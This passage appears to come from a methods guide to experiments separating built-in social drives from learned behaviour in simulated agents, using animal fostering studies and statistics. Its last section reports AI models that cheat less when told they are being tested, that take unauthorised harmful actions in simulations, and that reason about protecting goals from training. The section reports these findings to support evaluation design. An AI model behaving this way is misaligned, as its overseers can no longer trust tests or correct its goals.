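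The evidence from the fostered rats alone is weaker than it looks. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference between 1 of 8 and 5 of 8, using a chi-square test, which is a poor approximation for groups this small. Fisher's exact test counts the possibilities instead. Six of the 16 fostered rats became openers, and there are 8,008 ways to choose six rats from 16, all equally likely if the strain of the trapped rat made no difference. In 476 of them, at most one opener is in the group tested with its own strain, and in another 476, at most one is in the group tested with the foster strain. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 952/8,008, or about 0.12. The result depends heavily on one rat. If the rat with the most contact with his own strain hadn't become an opener, p would have been about 0.03.

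The evidence is stronger when all four groups are considered together. Unfostered rats favoured their own strain by 58 percentage points, and fostered rats favoured the other strain by 50. A rough test on the odds of becoming an opener suggests that a reversal this large would occur by chance only once or twice in a thousand experiments.

That comparison has a different weakness, because the fostered rats differed from the others in more than the strain they grew up with. They were more anxious, spending 33 seconds of every minute in the corners of an empty arena, compared with 25 for the others. Those that became openers started opening on day 8 on average, compared with day 4 or 5 in the other groups. The fostered rats were also born in the laboratory, while the others came from a supplier. The researchers acknowledge that they needed a group of Sprague-Dawley pups fostered by Sprague-Dawley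 mothers to tell whether fostering or the change of strain caused the anxiety.

Anxiety alone can't easily explain the reversal. If fostering just made rats too nervous to approach the tube, the fostered rats should have helped both strains less, but they freed Long-Evans strangers more often than unfostered rats did. The experiment was also only half of a swap. No Long-Evans rats grew up with Sprague-Dawleys, so we don't know whether the same rule applies to both strains.

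### Whom an agent helps and whether it helps

Upbringing changed whom the fostered rats helped. Among rats tested with their own strain, fostering reduced helping from 83% to 12.5%, but most of the fostered rats tested with Long-Evans strangers still helped. If the researchers had tested fostered rats only with their own strain, they might have wrongly concluded that rats learn to help from their families.

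We can measure how much an agent helps overall separately from how much it favours familiar partners. If F is its rate of helping partners of a familiar type and U is its rate for an unfamiliar type, the first measure is (F + U)/2 and the second is F − U.

| Rats | F | U | Overall helping | Preference for the familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fostered | 83% | 25% | 54% | 58 points |
| Fostered | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50 points |

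The preference for the familiar strain hardly changed. Overall helping fell by about 17 points, which may be due to anxiety, chance in such small groups, or a real effect of living with another strain.

Rats can also extend their help to a new strain later in life. When Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues housed Sprague-Dawley rats with a Long-Evans cagemate for at least two weeks, five of seven became openers for that cagemate. Another group lived with a Long-Evans rat for about two weeks and then with their own strain for a week or more. Eight of those 12 became openers for Long-Evans strangers. (Fisher's test puts these results close to the usual threshold too, at about 0.07 and 0.05 when compared with the 4 of 16 that had never met the strain.)

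The rats can't have copied the act of helping from their cagemates or foster families, who had no trapped companions to release at home. They gained familiarity from living with Long-Evans rats. The results don't show that rats learn the urge to help. They also don't show that the urge is inborn, because every rat in the study had grown up in company. The results fit a drive like Sympathy Reward, which works only for individuals one likes, with experience determining who they are.

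These results would also fit a wish for company. Charron, Talbot and colleagues (2024) reviewed 80 studies in *In search of prosociality in rodents* and note that some researchers doubt whether tasks like this measure helping, since the rat may just want contact. The artificial fish that preferred their own colour showed that a preference for the group one grew up with doesn't require a drive to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues say their earlier work ruled out a desire for contact as the explanation. In this experiment, however, opening the door early also gave the free rat more time with the other one, and rats often fought with strangers of a strain they didn't know. Some later studies avoid the problem by releasing the trapped animal into a separate compartment. In a food-sharing simulation, the agent could pass food through a hatch to a partner it never meets.

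Age at testing may also affect the preference. According to Charron and colleagues, adolescent rats tend to help both members of their own group and outsiders, while adults tend to help only their own group. A swap that tests agents only when they are young might therefore miss an effect of upbringing on whom they help.

### A social motive that survived a swap

Young mice of the B6 strain value company much more than young mice of another strain, BALB, and changing their mothers doesn't remove the difference. Panksepp and Lahvis (2007), in *Social reward among juvenile mice*, kept each mouse with three others on one kind of bedding and alone on another, switching every day. After ten days, they let it choose between the two. B6 mice preferred the bedding they associated with company, while BALB mice showed little preference. BALB mice learned as well as B6 mice when one kind of bedding was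 paired with food, so slow learning doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then exchanged pups between B6 and BALB mothers within 12 hours of birth. The difference still followed the pups' own strain (p = 0.02). The experiment had no same-strain fostering group. The pups also moved together, so they had a new mother but still lived with others of their own strain. A further experiment partly addressed the second problem by keeping two mice of each strain together on the social days, and the difference remained.

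Together with the rat results, this suggests that the strength of a social motive can depend on an animal's type, while its upbringing determines whom the motive favours. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different species and different tests. Swapping simulated agents between populations can measure both the strength of the motive and whom it favours in the same experiment.

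### Monkeys that learned to make peace

Upbringing can also change how often an animal does something friendly, even towards its own kind. Rhesus monkeys fight a lot and seldom reconcile afterwards, whereas the closely related stumptail macaques often do. In *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, de Waal and Johanowicz (1993) housed juveniles of the two species together for five months and then observed them with only their own species. Control rhesus monkeys of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without meeting any stumptails.

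A friendly approach after a fight could be a coincidence, so researchers need to know how often the two monkeys would have met anyway. De Waal (2000), in *Primates*, explains the usual method. An observer follows one opponent for a set period after the fight, such as ten minutes, and for the same time on another occasion with no fight beforehand. A pair is "attracted" if they make friendly contact sooner after the fight, and "dispersed" if they make it sooner on the other occasion.

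Conciliatory tendency = (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs)/all pairs

If 20 of 50 pairs are attracted and 5 are dispersed, the conciliatory tendency is 15/50, or 30%. A score of zero means fighting makes no difference to how soon two monkeys get together. Monkeys that are friendlier at all times don't score higher.

The proportion of fights that ended in reconciliation tripled in the rhesus monkeys that lived with stumptails. De Waal describes their conciliatory tendency as three to four times that of rhesus monkeys of the same age that had never met stumptails. The tendency rose gradually during the five months and stayed high for the six weeks of observation after the stumptails had gone.

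The rhesus monkeys may have copied the stumptails, but they also lived in a calmer society. Stumptails dominated the mixed groups, and physical aggression was rare (de Waal and Bonnie, 2009, *In Tune with Others*). A young rhesus monkey could have learned from its own experience that approaching a former opponent was safe. De Waal and Johanowicz suggest that contact with the more relaxed species changed the rhesus monkeys' social attitude. To separate copying from a change in attitude, an experimenter would need demonstrators that were just as gentle but never made up after fights.

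The persistence also doesn't show that each monkey had acquired a lasting habit. If its rhesus companions in those six weeks had also lived with stumptails, the monkeys could have kept the practice going among themselves. A stricter test would move each one alone into a group of rhesus monkeys that had never lived with stumptails. This study also lacked the reverse swap, because the stumptails dominated the mixed group and so weren't growing up in a rhesus society.

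De Waal and Bonnie describe a troop of wild baboons in Kenya that lost all its most aggressive males through a chance event. Male baboons leave home after puberty, and within ten years newcomers had replaced every male in the troop, but it remained more peaceful than its neighbours. The newcomers probably adapted to the troop, although this was a single troop and the gentler males may have been the ones that stayed.

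### Running the swap in a simulation

In a simulation, a researcher can swap agents in both directions and repeat the swap many times. The researcher first raises several separate populations of each type until their sharing rates stay level over several successive tests with learning switched off. The rates should also differ between the types. If A-type and B-type populations both share at 80%, growing up in one or the other may make no difference to sharing, and the researcher will learn little about upbringing from the swap.

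The test needs several populations of each type, because any one population may develop customs by chance. Suppose the average sharing rate of learners varies between populations of the same type with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and individual learners' rates vary within each population with a standard deviation of 20. Spreading 200 learners evenly over ten populations instead of putting them all in one reduces the standard error of the overall average from √(15² + 20²/200), or about 15 points, to √(15²/10 + 20²/200), or about 5.

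The researcher then freezes the demonstrators' weights. Otherwise they would learn from the newcomer while it learned from them, as the two macaque species could have done, and each newcomer would learn from slightly different demonstrators. Clearing the demonstrators' memories between episodes also stops them from gradually adapting to the newcomer.

Every learner starts from random weights. The researcher can use the same set of starting weights in all four cells, since the specification is in the reward function and not in the network. Several other parts of the program can carry traits from one population to another, so the researcher must reset these too:

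- stored episodes that the training program replays
- the agent's memory, and any network it has trained to read other agents' feelings
- running averages that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the size of its steps or rewards
- food stores and tools that earlier agents left in the world

Many programs divide each reward by a running average of reward size, which is easy to overlook. If a learner inherits that average from a population whose rewards were twice as large, its drives start at half their intended strength, even though the written specification hasn't changed.

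Each world should contain only one learner, since peers can teach each other. The rat experiment came close to this by leaving a single Sprague-Dawley pup in each litter.

The agents' appearance needs to vary independently of their type. If all the A-type demonstrators were orange, the researcher couldn't tell whether learners responded to what the demonstrators did or to how they looked. The researcher can instead make half the populations of each type orange and half blue, then test every learner with hungry partners of both colours. If a learner from an orange population feeds orange partners and ignores blue ones, its upbringing has affected whom it helps. If A-type learners feed partners of both colours more often than B-type learners do, wherever they grew up, the specification affects how much they help.

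Learners may also copy demonstrators more when they get on well with them. De Waal and Bonnie report an experiment in which capuchin monkeys watched a companion open one of three boxes and then chose a box themselves. When only the companion got food, the monkeys chose the same box 58.8% of the time if the two had a friendly relationship and 45.0% of the time if they had a poor one, compared with 33.3% by chance. If A-type demonstrators are friendlier, learners may copy them more for that reason alone. The researcher can check for this by measuring how closely learners in all four cells copy the route around the five posts.

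Frozen demonstrators can still react to what a learner does, but they can't learn to avoid or trust it. This is a drawback because older agents in a real society might treat newcomers of the two types differently, as the B6 mothers treated foster pups differently from their own. To study such effects, a designer can repeat the swap with demonstrators that keep learning, but then won't know exactly what example each learner saw.

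### When nobody knows the specification

The swap requires two types of agent, but the researcher doesn't need to know what their drives are, just as nobody knew the rats' drives. A swap can show that the difference between two types comes from something in the agents themselves, but not whether A-type agents care about their partners or just enjoy carrying food.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, address this problem by moving agents between groups and inferring their rewards from what they do. They assume that agent i in a group of n agents has the reward

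R_i = r_i + [λ_i/(n − 1)] × (sum of r_k for the other agents)

Here r_i is the agent's intrinsic reward, which reflects only its own interests, and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, and one with a negative λ prefers them to do badly. In a pair, an agent with λ = 1 values its partner's reward as much as its own.

Watching the agent in one group doesn't show how much it enjoys deliveries themselves (r) and how much it cares about the partner's gain (λ). Suppose an observer infers that delivering a meal is worth 3 units to the agent when the partner gains 4, so r + 4λ = 3. The agent might enjoy deliveries and care nothing for the partner (r = 3, λ = 0), or enjoy them less and care about the partner (r = 1, λ = 0.5). The agent then moves to a partner that gains only 2 units from a meal, and the observer infers that a delivery is worth 2 units to the agent, so r + 2λ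 = 2. Only r = 1 and λ = 0.5 satisfy both equations.

The real problem is harder because an observer sees actions, not values, and must also infer the partners' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can still recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, given n + 1 agents in groups of n, with each agent appearing in two sufficiently different groups. The proof assumes that all the agents respond well to one another, with some randomness in their choices.

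Whether two groups of companions are different enough depends on the rank of a matrix. Let T_a be the table of probabilities for the next state when the agent takes action a among a given group, and let γ be the discount on future rewards. For each action, the observer puts I − γT_a for the first group, where I is the identity matrix, beside the same expression for the second, then stacks the results for all the actions. The groups are different enough when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of possible states. If the companions in both groups behave identically, the two halves of the matrix are the same and its rank can't exceed |S|, so the second group adds nothing.

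Villin and Dimitrakakis developed a practical method that doesn't assume perfect play. It first estimates how the agents behave, then favours rewards under which each agent's behaviour would be nearly the best response to the others. They tested it on randomly generated games with three players drawn from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 when the demonstrations came from all four possible groups and 0.352 when the same number came from one group.

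They also tried a version of the cooking game with three mildly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in estimated altruism from 0.076 to 0.008. They then replaced a chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and had an adjustable level of altruism. The remaining chef did better as they raised the AI's altruism. With a rival method that had observed only one pair, raising the AI's altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the method had misjudged what the chef wanted.

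An estimate of λ shows how much an agent cares about others, but not why. A λ of 0.5 could come from a term in the reward function or from a goal learned from demonstrators, as with the agents that inferred how much to value sharing from two groups of people. Estimating λ in a swap experiment can distinguish these sources. The researcher freezes the learners from all four cells, because the method assumes fixed preferences, and estimates λ for each. The concern for others comes from the specification if λ depends on the learner's type regardless of its demonstrators, and from learning if λ depends on the demonstrators.

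The method also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, but the rats plainly weren't. Suppose the agent in the example has λ = 0.5 for the first partner, whose type is familiar, and λ = 0 for the second, whose type is not. A delivery is then worth 3 units with the first partner and 1 with the second. An observer who assumes a single λ would solve r + 4λ = 3 and r + 2λ = 1 and get λ = 1 and r = −1. The agent would appear to dislike carrying food and to care about everyone as much as itself, when it actually likes carrying food and cares only about partners of the familiar type. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating a separate λ for each type of partner, and by observing the agent with at least two partners of each type that behave differently from each other.

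## Deciding which behaviours survived

A specification usually aims at several behaviours, and an agent's upbringing may change only some of them. An agent might comfort distressed partners wherever it grows up, but queue for food only where everyone else queues. A single estimate of the agent's altruism would not show this difference, so the researcher has to judge each behaviour separately, by a rule written down before the tests.

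### What counts as survival

A behaviour survives an upbringing d if agents with the full specification still show it more often than agents with no social drives from the same upbringing, by more than a margin m:

Y(1, d) − Y(0, d) > m

The rate alone can overstate the drives' effect. If agents with drives raised among kind demonstrators comfort 80% of distressed partners, and agents without drives from the same upbringing comfort 60%, the difference is only 20 percentage points. The margin m should be the smallest difference that would change the designer's decision. A team that wouldn't keep a drive that adds less than 10 percentage points should set m at 10 points.

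The difference should also stay above m when the researcher removes other things that may be supporting the behaviour. Both groups of agents go through the same four tests.

| Test | What changes | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators gone | The agent is away from everyone it grew up with | It was following live examples |
| New recipients | The partner is a stranger, sometimes of an unfamiliar type | The behaviour was tied to particular partners |
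| Higher cost | Helping uses up more of the agent's food | The drive is too weak to pay for the behaviour |
| No observer | Nobody but the recipient is present | Onlookers' reactions were sustaining it |

In the first test, the agent has to leave its peers as well as its demonstrators. Otherwise the agent and its peers may keep the practice going among themselves, as the rhesus macaques could have done after the stumptails left.

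The researcher should use the specification to decide how far to raise the agent's loss from giving. In the earlier example, the drive made giving a meal worth 3 units and the agent lost 2 by giving it. Raising the loss to 2.5 units is a fair test because the reward function still favours giving. At 3.5 units it favours keeping the food, so an agent that does so isn't evidence against the drive. The agent also needs a way to detect that the loss has increased. If it lost 2 units every time while it was growing up, and its weights are now frozen, it may keep giving however large the loss becomes. The researcher can vary the loss during the agent's upbringing and make it visible to the agent, or run this test with learning on.

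Even without onlookers, the recipient's gratitude can give the agent Approval Reward. Passing food through a hatch, so that the recipient never sees who sent it, removes this source of approval too. An agent that still shares food may yet be driven by approval, since it could be acting out of habit or imagining an audience.

Requiring a behaviour to pass all four tests makes it unlikely to be wrongly counted as having survived, but a behaviour that comes from a real drive can easily fail one test by chance. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting the drive and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It is better to report the four results separately. Each test should use a fresh copy of the trained agent so that one test can't affect the next.

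### Freezing the weights and letting them change

Agents that grew up with demonstrators should take the same two tests as those that grew up without them. The first freezes their weights to show what they acquired, and the second leaves learning on to show whether their reward maintains it. An agent that learned sharing by copying should keep sharing while its weights are frozen. With learning on and the demonstrators gone, its sharing should gradually fade, because it loses food with every gift and gets nothing back. An agent with a strong enough drive should keep sharing, because it gains reward each time it gives.

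However, habits can fade very slowly, because a reinforcement learner that has become almost certain of its choice seldom tries anything else and may not discover that keeping the food would earn more. All groups therefore need the same amount of random exploration, and the test should run until the sharing rate of the agents without drives has levelled off. If their rate never falls, either the habit is unusually slow to fade or the task rewards sharing, and we can learn little about the drives from the other group's continued sharing.

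A harder test is whether the drive can restore a behaviour that the agent has mostly lost. The researcher penalises comforting until both groups do it only 5% of the time, then removes the penalty and lets them learn without demonstrators. If only the agents with the drive recover the behaviour, the drive can rebuild it, and slow forgetting can't explain the result. The researcher stops at 5% rather than zero because an agent that never comforts anyone will never collect the reward for it.

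Deleting a drive from an agent that has stopped learning normally changes nothing, because reward affects behaviour through learning. If a trained agent is still learning when the drive is deleted, and its comforting then fades as fast as it does in agents that never had the drive, the drive was maintaining the comforting.

Approval makes these results harder to interpret. Suppose agents learned to queue because their demonstrators admired it. They keep queueing if their weights are frozen, but gradually stop if learning is on, because nobody is there to approve. This pattern looks like copying. To tell the two apart, the researcher can add onlookers that approve of queueing but never queue themselves. Agents with Approval Reward should then start queueing again, unlike agents that only copy.

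### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Agents with the full specification ("drives on") and agents with no social drives ("drives off") grew up under each of the three conditions, with 20 cohorts in each cell. The researcher then froze their weights, separated them from their demonstrators and measured three behaviours with new partners. Comforting means going to a distressed partner and staying until it recovers. Queueing means waiting for a turn at the food, and gift-giving means handing spare food to a partner that isn't hungry.

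| Behaviour | Drives | No demonstrators | Prosocial demonstrators | Selfish demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | On | 55% | 80% | 40% |
| Comforting | Off | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Queueing | On | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| Queueing | Off | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Gift-giving | On | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Gift-giving | Off | 10% | 60% | 10% |

These rates give the four contrasts defined earlier, in percentage points:

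| Contrast | Comforting | Queueing | Gift-giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive effect without demonstrators | 55 − 5 = 50 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Demonstrator pull without drives | 60 − 5 = 55 | 35 − 10 = 25 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Demonstrator pull with drives | 80 − 40 = 40 | 85 − 10 = 75 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Interaction | 40 − 55 = −15 | 75 − 25 = +50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

The drives raise comforting by 50 points among agents that never saw anyone do it, so comforting has a direct drive behind it. Agents also copy it readily, and those without drives reach 60% if their demonstrators comfort others. Among agents raised with prosocial demonstrators, the drives add only 20 points, so testing only those agents would have understated the drives' effect.

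The drives have no effect on queueing unless somebody demonstrates it, but then they triple the demonstrators' effect, from 25 points to 75, which means a drive is amplifying copying. That drive could be Approval Reward, or it could be Sympathy Reward in agents that had to be shown how queueing helps. The single-drive knockouts would help to decide between them.

Gift-giving comes from copying alone, since the drives make no difference to it in any column. A designer who saw agents with the full specification giving presents 60% of the time might easily have credited the specification.

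Under selfish demonstrators, the drives still raise comforting by 40 − 5 = 35 points, which is 70% of the 50-point effect without demonstrators. This ratio is convenient for comparing specifications, but it is undefined for queueing, where both effects are zero. Real data would hide the problem, because chance would make both effects slightly different from zero. For example, a drive effect of 1 point without demonstrators and 4 points among selfish ones would give 400% survival. The researcher should calculate the ratio only when the drive effect without demonstrators is clearly larger than the margin.

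### Why the cohort is the unit

If each cohort in the example contains four agents, every cell has 80 agents but only 20 independent observations, because one agent that discovers comforting by chance can pass it to the other three. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* gives the example of taking blood pressure from both arms of ten people. This provides ten independent measurements, not 20, because someone with a high reading in one arm will also have one in the other.

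Rodent researchers have this problem with littermates, which share genes, a womb and a nest. When researchers give a substance to a pregnant female, her whole litter gets the same treatment, so *Controlling litter effects to enhance rigor and reproducibility with rodent models* treats the litter as the experimental unit. It adds that most studies wrongly count each animal separately. Differences between litters account for 30–60% of the variability commonly found in behavioural studies, according to *Methods for Assessing Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Mice*.

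A standard formula shows how much this inflates the sample. If k cohorts have n agents each, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same cohort, the effective number of independent agents is

k × n/[1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 20 cohorts of four and ρ = 0.5, the 80 agents give as much information as 80/2.5 = 32 independent agents. Treating all 80 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6, which raises a test's false-positive rate from 5% to about 21%.

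*Controlling litter effects* lists three remedies. Researchers can use one randomly chosen animal per litter, average the animals in each litter, or fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation within and between litters separately. Averaging each cohort is the simplest choice for the grid. *Considering Litter Effects in Preclinical Research* also recommends keeping litters to similar sizes. Size matters for simulated agents too, because a cohort of eight is more likely than a cohort of four to include an agent that discovers comforting by accident.

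Testing each agent a thousand times gives a more precise figure for that agent, but it doesn't add cohorts or give any information about how the next agent would turn out.

### How many cohorts are enough

Agents that grow up alone can turn out very differently under identical conditions because each run starts from a different random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm, with identical settings, on a simulated running robot. When the researchers split the runs into two sets of five, the averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds were different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later analysis of a set of Atari games, in which only comparing averages from five runs per game would have shown an improvement more than half the time when there was none.

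Adding a few runs helps a lot at first. In *CRAX*, a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten. An interaction needs more seeds because it combines four averages, each with its own error.

Suppose the cohort averages in the worked example have a standard deviation of 15 points in every cell. With 20 cohorts, the standard errors are:

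- for one cell, 15/√20, or about 3.4 points
- for a difference between two cells, √2 × 3.35, or about 4.7 points
- for an interaction, √4 × 3.35, or about 6.7 points

A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 8 points for a difference and 11 for an interaction. Halving these margins would take four times as many cohorts.

| Drive effect, with 90% interval | No demonstrators | Prosocial demonstrators | Selfish demonstrators |
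|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 50 (42 to 58) | 20 (12 to 28) | 35 (27 to 43) |
| Queueing | 0 (−8 to 8) | 50 (42 to 58) | 0 (−8 to 8) |
| Gift-giving | 0 (−8 to 8) | 0 (−8 to 8) | 0 (−8 to 8) |

Comforting survives all three upbringings in this test with a margin of 10 points, because every interval lies above 10. Its survival ratio is 70%, but that estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of roughly 51% to 89%.

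The 50-point interaction for queueing is far too large to be due to chance. The interaction for comforting is −15, only 2.2 standard errors from zero, which would be just significant if it were the only result being tested (p ≈ 0.03). But the researcher is testing three main contrasts for each of three behaviours, and dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine gives about 0.006. The p-value for comforting is well above that.

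Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs from the error rates a researcher will accept, and warn that the answer can be wrong if the data don't suit the statistical test. The worked example has this problem. A cell that averages 5% with a standard deviation of 15 points must have many cohorts at or near zero and a few much higher, so its data are far from normally distributed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), by the same team, compares how several tests perform on skewed data and unequal variances. The pilot should show what the data look like before the researcher chooses a test.

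Researchers can get more precision from the same number of runs by using identical seeds in every arm. If one seed produces a rich world and another a poor one, that difference cancels when they compare arms within a seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the saving. When two arms vary equally and their results have correlation ρ across seeds,

SE_paired = SE_independent × √(1 − ρ)

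Sharma tested this on a simulated economy of 100 households whose government learned a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero.

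If all four cells of an interaction had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, pairing would reduce its standard error from 6.7 points to 4.7. Deleting a drive may send an agent down a completely different path, so the correlation could be much lower than in Sharma's economy, where a given seed seems to have led to much the same tax regime with or without basic income. The correlation is worth checking in the pilot, because pairing makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

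### Showing that a drive makes no difference

Calling gift-giving "copying alone" means claiming that the drives have no effect on it. Failing to find an effect isn't enough to support that claim, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. With only three cohorts per cell and the same spread, a difference of 30 points between agents with and without drives would not be statistically significant.

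An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts by supposing that the drives change the behaviour by at least m in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data rule that out. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the test has two parts, one for each direction, and each allows a 5% error.)

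With m at 10 points, gift-giving passes in all three columns because its intervals run from −8 to 8, so the drives don't affect it enough to matter. Queueing passes in the columns with no demonstrators and with selfish demonstrators, which supports the claim that the drives need an example to have an effect.

The interaction for gift-giving does not pass. Its estimate is zero, but the interval runs from −11 to 11, so the true interaction could be slightly larger than the margin, and the result is undecided. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true interaction is zero, the researcher would need a standard error of about 3.4 points, which takes nearly 80 cohorts per cell. A team that expects to argue that a drive does nothing should plan for that many cohorts from the start. Widening the margin afterwards to fit the interval would defeat the margin's purpose.

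### Ceilings and floors

Even after a careful pilot, some rates will end up close to 0% or 100%. In the worked example, the drives raise comforting by 50 percentage points without demonstrators, and prosocial demonstrators raise it by 55 points without drives. If the two effects added up, agents with both would comfort 5 + 50 + 55 = 110% of distressed partners. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, comparing the prosocial and no-demonstrator columns must give an interaction of −10 or lower, and in this example it is −30.

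The main interaction compares the prosocial column with the selfish one, where adding the effects would predict 95%. Because this is below 100%, the ceiling doesn't force the result of −15, but it may still contribute. The researcher can check this by repeating the calculation in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. The interaction is then −1.56 for comforting and +2.35 for queueing, so both keep their signs. If a sign changed, whether the drives strengthened or weakened the demonstrators' effect would depend on the scale.

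The survival ratio has a similar problem when rates are near zero. Agents without drives comfort only 5% of partners when they have no demonstrators, so selfish demonstrators can hardly lower the rate. In log-odds, the drive effect on comforting falls from 3.15 without demonstrators to 2.54 with selfish ones, so 81% of the effect survives, compared with 70% in percentage points.

A better solution is to use a measure on which scores won't bunch up near the maximum. For example, two groups of agents may both comfort 98% of partners when they have to give up 1 unit of food to do it. If the researcher keeps raising the amount, one group may stop at 2 units and the other at 5.

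### Drives that can replace each other

When either of two drives is enough by itself, single-drive knockouts can be badly misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents without demonstrators comfort their partners at these rates:

| Specification | Comforting |
|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward | 55% |
| Approval Reward only | 50% |
| Sympathy Reward only | 52% |
| Neither | 5% |

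Removing Sympathy Reward lowers comforting by 5 points, and removing Approval Reward lowers it by 3. Both drops are below the 10-point margin, so a researcher who ran only these two knockouts would conclude that neither drive mattered. But removing both drives lowers comforting by 50 points, so a designer who dropped both as unnecessary would lose nearly all of it.

With two drives, the grid already includes every combination, but four drives have 16 combinations, which may be too many to run. A smaller design adds four types of agent, each with only one social drive. Together with the four single-drive knockouts, the full specification and the agents with no social drives, these make ten rows. The knockouts show whether the behaviour needs a particular drive, and the one-drive agents show whether that drive is enough by itself. This design can still miss a behaviour that depends on a particular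 pair of drives.

An agent trained without Sympathy Reward might also compensate by learning that comforting others earns gratitude, which it would not have needed to learn if it had the drive. To test for this, the researcher can remove Sympathy Reward from trained agents and let them keep learning. If comforting drops and then recovers, another part of the agents' reward now sustains it. If comforting never drops, the other drives were probably already strong enough to sustain it.

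### Agents that recognise the test

All these tests assume that agents behave in a test as they would elsewhere. OpenAI notes that language models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes simulated tasks in which eight models could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Newer models from the AI company Anthropic did so less often than its earlier model Mythos 5. But they also considered the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

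When agents suspect a test, the direction of the error depends on which of them help more as a result. If agents without social drives also help more because they think someone is assessing them, the difference between the groups shrinks and a real drive may seem to have no effect. If only agents with Approval Reward help more, the difference grows. Removing the visible onlookers doesn't create an unobserved condition, because an agent that suspects a test still has an observer in mind.

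One way to measure the problem is to tell some agents that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried this with two Anthropic models on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. When an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but the method is easy to reuse. A researcher can give such a line to half the agents in every arm and calculate the drive effect with and without it. A large change means that the drive effect depends partly on what the agents believe about the test. A small change does not rule this out, because capable agents may have recognised the test without being told.

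Letting agents learn during the test introduces another difficulty, because an agent may reason about how its actions will affect its training. In a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that a language model occasionally did this without any prompting. It considered, for example, that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect unwanted goals in the same way.

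An agent that learned kindness from demonstrators might keep helping at a loss because it expects that training would otherwise make it selfish. Its helping would then persist with learning on, as it would if a built-in drive maintained it. The researcher can test for this by telling some frozen agents that they are still learning and others that they are not. Their weights can't change in either case, so a difference in helping must come from what they believe. Højmark and Newman also recommend studying such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, which fits well with testing saved copies at several ages.

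Small agents trained from scratch have never read about experiments, but they can still learn to treat test episodes differently. If the demonstrators are absent only during the test, their absence marks the episode as unusual. Removing them at random times throughout the agent's upbringing eliminates this cue. Strangers who appear only in the test would also mark it as unusual, so they should appear occasionally long before it, without helping anyone or needing help.
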